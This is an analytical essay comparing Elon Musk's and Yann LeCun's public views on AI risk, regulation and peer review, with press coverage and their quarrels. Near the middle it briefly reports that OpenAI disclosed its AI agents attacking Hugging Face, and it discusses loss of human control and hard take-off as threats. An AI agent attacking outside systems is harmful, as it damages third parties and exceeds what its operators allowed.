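Musk's tone changed once he had a leading model of his own to sell. In July 2025, while presenting xAI's Grok 4, which he called the smartest AI in the world, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and said it would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because he would at least like to be alive to see it, according to Fortune (2025). He had expressed the same thought in Paris, along with a joke about not causing the apocalypse.

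By July 2026 Musk saw no way to stop AI's momentum. He told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought people were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees, according to a transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Even with a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", he said, "because the most likely outcome is incredible abundance for all".

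The best reply to that is Musk's own argument from 2023, that AI needs a regulator because the most likely outcome is not the only possible one. His idea of a good outcome had also become strange. He now expected humans to lose control of AI and looked forward to the abundance, whereas many people who worry about AI consider a permanent loss of human control a catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably.

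Minton Beddoes asked Musk twice whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. The website that published the transcript summarises his answer as yes, but in the transcript he first says the risk is "not zero" and, when asked again, talks about the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same odds of blowing up, and he said he would. That question is easier than the one about AI because a rocket's passengers choose to take the risk.

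Musk still wanted new models checked, but now mainly by rival labs rather than the government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that under his plan, the leading companies would talk every few weeks about safety, and each would get a week or two to examine the others' models before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had found. Musk said officials without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to judge whether a model should be released. He wanted the system in place immediately. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that he would include Chinese labs, which would report risks to both Washington and Beijing. This is at least an attempt to answer Hinton's objection about China.

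This plan is much more specific than anything Musk had said in Paris, and rivals do have the expertise to review each other's releases. Musk also trusted their motives. In the fuller transcript that 赵 gives in *马斯克最新访谈*, he argued that fierce competitors will not hesitate to say that somebody else's release should wait. But competitors gain when a rival is delayed, so they would also be tempted to report dangers that don't exist. They might also learn to go easy on each other, because every reviewer will soon be under review. Under Musk's plan, the officials he had just described as out of their depth would have to distinguish honest warnings from tactical ones.

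Musk's company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, through which six of its competitors already shared information about threats. The Economist wrote that Musk's choice to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests".

Musk recorded that interview a day or so before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve AI more slowly. Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Musk replied, "Dario is right".

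Slowing down is not stopping, so this doesn't flatly contradict what he had said about the button. But it is hard to reconcile with his telling Minton Beddoes that his philosophy was to "enjoy the ride". The summer's incidents may have changed his mind. His commercial position may also have mattered, because a company that is behind loses less from a slowdown. Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reports that in July he had conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI". That can't be the whole explanation for the agreement, though, since Amodei was asking for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead.

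Musk's forecast had hardly changed since Paris. He still expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and thought the result would probably be good. He had changed his mind about who should oversee AI, and more than once about whether anyone could slow its development. His three words on X don't show whether he would slow work on his own company's models if other companies slowed theirs.

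## How the press framed the contrast, and where the two men disagreed

None of the main reports from Paris presented Musk and LeCun as direct opponents. Reporters who covered LeCun mostly contrasted him with Hinton and Bengio, while those who covered Musk also wrote about Twitter and Tesla. The two men did quarrel directly, but elsewhere and mostly about other subjects.

### LeCun against the other "godfathers"

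The BBC interviewed LeCun at Meta's event and led with jobs and the "godfathers" of AI. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* retold the interview and described his comments as "in stark contrast" to Hinton's and Bengio's. TechSpot also opened with job losses and extinction, then turned to Hinton's departure from Google. The phrase "preposterously ridiculous" probably entered the coverage through the BBC interview, since Taylor's quotations match ones that other outlets credit to it.

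Soon afterwards, Verdict applied the phrase to warnings that human-level AI was imminent, while *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Will Douglas Heaven's article for MIT Technology Review, applied it to "doomerism" in general. These are different claims, because a person can think human-level AI is decades away and still expect it to be dangerous when it arrives. ABC News later believed that LeCun had made the remark to MIT Technology Review because Heaven's article had printed it, though as something LeCun had said the week before.

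The split between the prizewinners was news partly because some journalists had missed it. On 31 May, Fortune (2023) wrongly included LeCun when it described all three "godfathers" as warning the industry to slow down. He was already saying in public that he disagreed with Hinton about extinction.

Kahn's newsletter of 14 June framed the dispute more widely, as one between AI optimists and "doomers". He put LeCun next to Marc Andreessen, whose essay divided the people warning of doom into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from the economic historian Bruce Yandle, who used them to explain why preachers and illegal sellers might both support a ban on alcohol. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists believe in AI doom as a kind of religion, and the bootleggers hope that regulation will keep competitors out. LeCun had made the bootlegger argument himself on the Tuesday, about the companies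 that wanted licences. Kahn thought the essay worth reading but accused Andreessen of attacking straw men and being far too relaxed about the potential harm from existing systems. The essay's bigger problem is that knowing why somebody believes in a danger doesn't tell you whether it is real. Kahn didn't mention Musk, whose years of warnings and new AI company could have made him an example of either type.

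A day later, Taylor contrasted LeCun's view with a poll of 119 chief executives at an invitation-only Yale summit. In the poll, 42% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years (34% said it could happen within ten years, and 8% said it could take as little as five). The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried", so the majority was on LeCun's side, although Taylor's headline presented him as the dissenter.

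The poll is weak evidence about the danger itself. The respondents Taylor named ran companies like Walmart and Coca-Cola, and "has the potential to" is a much weaker claim than "will". The answers also add up to 100% without including the view that the danger was real but more than ten years off. Either nobody at the summit held that view, which would be surprising, or the poll didn't offer it. LeCun doesn't mention the poll in any of his quoted remarks, so the contrast was Taylor's.

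Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, made a similar contrast between American AI leaders, who were asking for regulation, and Macron, who promised at the fair to "invest like crazy". But they quoted Macron only on investment, which doesn't show whether he worried about extinction. He could have worried about it and still wanted French startups to catch up with American ones.

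Heaven asked why the idea of extinction by AI had spread so fast. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told him that "ghost stories are contagious". François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that companies gain when people fear their products, because fear makes the products look powerful. *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme* (Low, 2023) reposted the article on 20 June, four days after Musk's interview with Lévy. The article mentions Musk only as one of the celebrities who had raised the alarm years earlier without being AI experts.

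### Musk, Twitter and Tesla

Reuters gave Musk's views on AI the most prominence. Its headline and first sentence were about regulation and the pause, and Dunya News's copy of the dispatch also quotes him as saying, "I am in favour of AI regulation." Berthelot's twelve-paragraph Bloomberg article covered Twitter in the first six paragraphs and AI in the next three. AFP's dispatch in Malay Mail led with European governments' competition for Tesla's investment and gave AI two sentences.

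Reuters and Fortune ran different headlines on Musk's remarks about the pause. Reuters reported that he had repeated his call for regulation and reaffirmed his support for the pause, while Mollman wrote in his Fortune headline that Musk never thought anyone would agree to it. Both headlines probably rest on the same answer, about why Musk signed the letter in March, so it's not certain that he was asking for a pause again in June.

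Mollman also listed critics of the pause, including Bill Gates and the US senator Mike Rounds, but not LeCun. Mollman had an obvious chance to contrast the two men, since LeCun had been in Paris attacking proposals to regulate AI three days before Musk spoke there, and Kahn had reported it for the same magazine. Taylor and CNBC came closest to doing this, as each included one of Musk's older warnings in a report about LeCun, but both reports appeared before Musk spoke in Paris.

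### Proposition by proposition

The table below compares what reporters quoted or paraphrased from Paris that week. "Unknown" means that none of them reported a clear answer.

| Proposition | LeCun | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI will come | Yes | Yes |
| When | Years or perhaps decades away | Unknown |
| The likeliest outcome is good | Yes | Yes |
| People could lose control of AI | No | Unknown: he warned of catastrophe but didn't say how it would happen |
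| Developers can be trusted to stop | Yes | Apparently not, since he wanted a referee and never expected a pause |
| The state should act before harm occurs | Not by licensing the training of large models; unknown for finished products | Yes, though he proposed no particular rule |
| Research itself should be restricted | No | For six months, if he still wanted the pause; otherwise unknown |

The two men agreed on a lot. LeCun told CNN at the fair that AI might bring a new Renaissance, an idea close to Musk's age of abundance. LeCun added that machines smarter than people were "not for tomorrow" and that many people in the history of AI had wrongly promised truly intelligent machines within ten years, according to The Brand Berries' *Meta And Amazon Bosses Make The Case For AI Optimism*.

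They may even have been closer on regulation than they sounded. LeCun told CNN that government regulation of research and development would be "very counterproductive", which leaves room for rules about finished products. Musk didn't tell Lévy whether his proposed regulator would inspect laboratories or only their products. A law that covered products but not research might have suited LeCun, but it probably wouldn't have been enough for Musk, because the letter he signed was about training AI systems.

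LeCun also saw a serious danger in AI, but he thought it could come from the remedy his opponents proposed. On Twitter he warned Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that regulating open research could leave a few companies in control of AI, which he considered the most dangerous scenario of all (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes the post).

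Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether people would notice a dangerous AI while they could still do something about it. LeCun believed they would. If so, developers can stop in time, researchers can work freely and governments can wait for real problems to appear. Musk had told Fox News in April that rules made after a disaster might come too late because "the AI may be in control at that point", a comment Competition Policy International included in its report of his Paris remarks. If he was right, waiting would be reckless, even if AI will probably turn out well.

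LeCun told CNN that people's opinions about regulating research diverge depending on whether they think AI is "intrinsically dangerous". He and Musk would still have disagreed if they had agreed on a date for superhuman AI, because its gradual arrival helps only if people recognise the danger when they see it.

### The quarrels they did have

LeCun had answered Musk on this premise a few weeks before the fair. Musk had said in April that AI was more dangerous than badly designed aircraft or badly made cars because it had a "non-trivial" probability of destroying civilization. LeCun called this "completely false" on Harry Stebbings's podcast (Adhikary, 2023, *'Completely ridiculous'*). The phrase in that headline was about a narrower theory called "hard take-off", the idea, as LeCun described it, that a superintelligent system would start improving itself the minute somebody turned it on,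 and the world would be destroyed.

LeCun argued that no process in the real world stays exponential for very long, and that such a system would have to recruit all the world's resources. The first point is true but doesn't prove much, because epidemics also stop growing exponentially, often after killing many people. The point about resources is stronger, because a machine can't quickly build factories and power stations by thinking.

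Musk hadn't mentioned hard take-off in the statement LeCun was answering. LeCun supposed Musk had got the idea from reading Yudkowsky or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument against hard take-off doesn't address the possibility that people lose control slowly, by handing over one decision after another to systems that make better decisions. It does count against a loss of control without any warning, which is also what Kahn heard LeCun call preposterous in June. So LeCun's remark in Paris essentially repeated part of an answer he had already given Musk, though the reporters there didn't make the connection.

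By May 2024 the two were insulting each other on X, and only a small part of the quarrel was about AI risk. Musk was advertising jobs at xAI for people who believed in a "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth". LeCun replied with a list of what they would have to put up with, which VentureBeat printed. Their boss would claim that their problem would be solved next year, that their work would kill everyone and had to be paused ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"), and that he loved truth, while he spread conspiracy theories on his own platform. The jibe about next year reflects a real disagreement about timing. The one about killing everyone accuses Musk of hypocrisy, which would not make him wrong about the danger.

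Musk then asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years, and LeCun answered that he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022. "That's nothing, you're going soft," Musk wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024). Musk also said that Tesla no longer used convolutional neural networks much, referring to the image-recognition method that LeCun helped introduce in 1989. LeCun asked how a car could interpret its camera images in real time without them.

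They also argued over whether unpublished research counts as science. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is critical of both men, called the dispute a 1–1 draw. He agreed with Musk about publication, since companies do plenty of science without publishing it, and with LeCun that Musk was damaging his legacy with his politics and hype. Musk also insulted LeCun, saying he was "just following orders" at Meta. LeCun was a little more generous. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, he praised Musk's cars, rockets, solar panels and satellites before saying what he disliked about him.

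LeCun returned to AI risk a week later. Entrepreneur reported that he listed "AGI will kill us all, lets pause" among Musk's "blatantly false predictions", along with a promise of a million robotaxis by 2020. The date for the robotaxis had passed, but the warning about AGI was never a prediction of that kind. Musk had told Lévy that a good outcome was most likely and that the bad one was worth preventing, so humanity's survival to 2024 didn't refute him.

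In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure" and wouldn't be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier. He said the founding team had left or been fired, Musk's treatment of them made it hard to hire good people, and the company was renting its computers to others to recover its costs. The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure* supports the renting claim, reporting that Google alone pays around $920 million a month. But a company can rent computers to its rivals and still build a good model. LeCun also had a competing interest, since his startup is betting against the kind of model xAI sells. Musk has said LeCun has been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

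LeCun was in Paris for VivaTech that month. Fortune (2026) reported that he also warned CNBC there of a "big bubble explosion" if AI companies failed to cut their costs fast enough.
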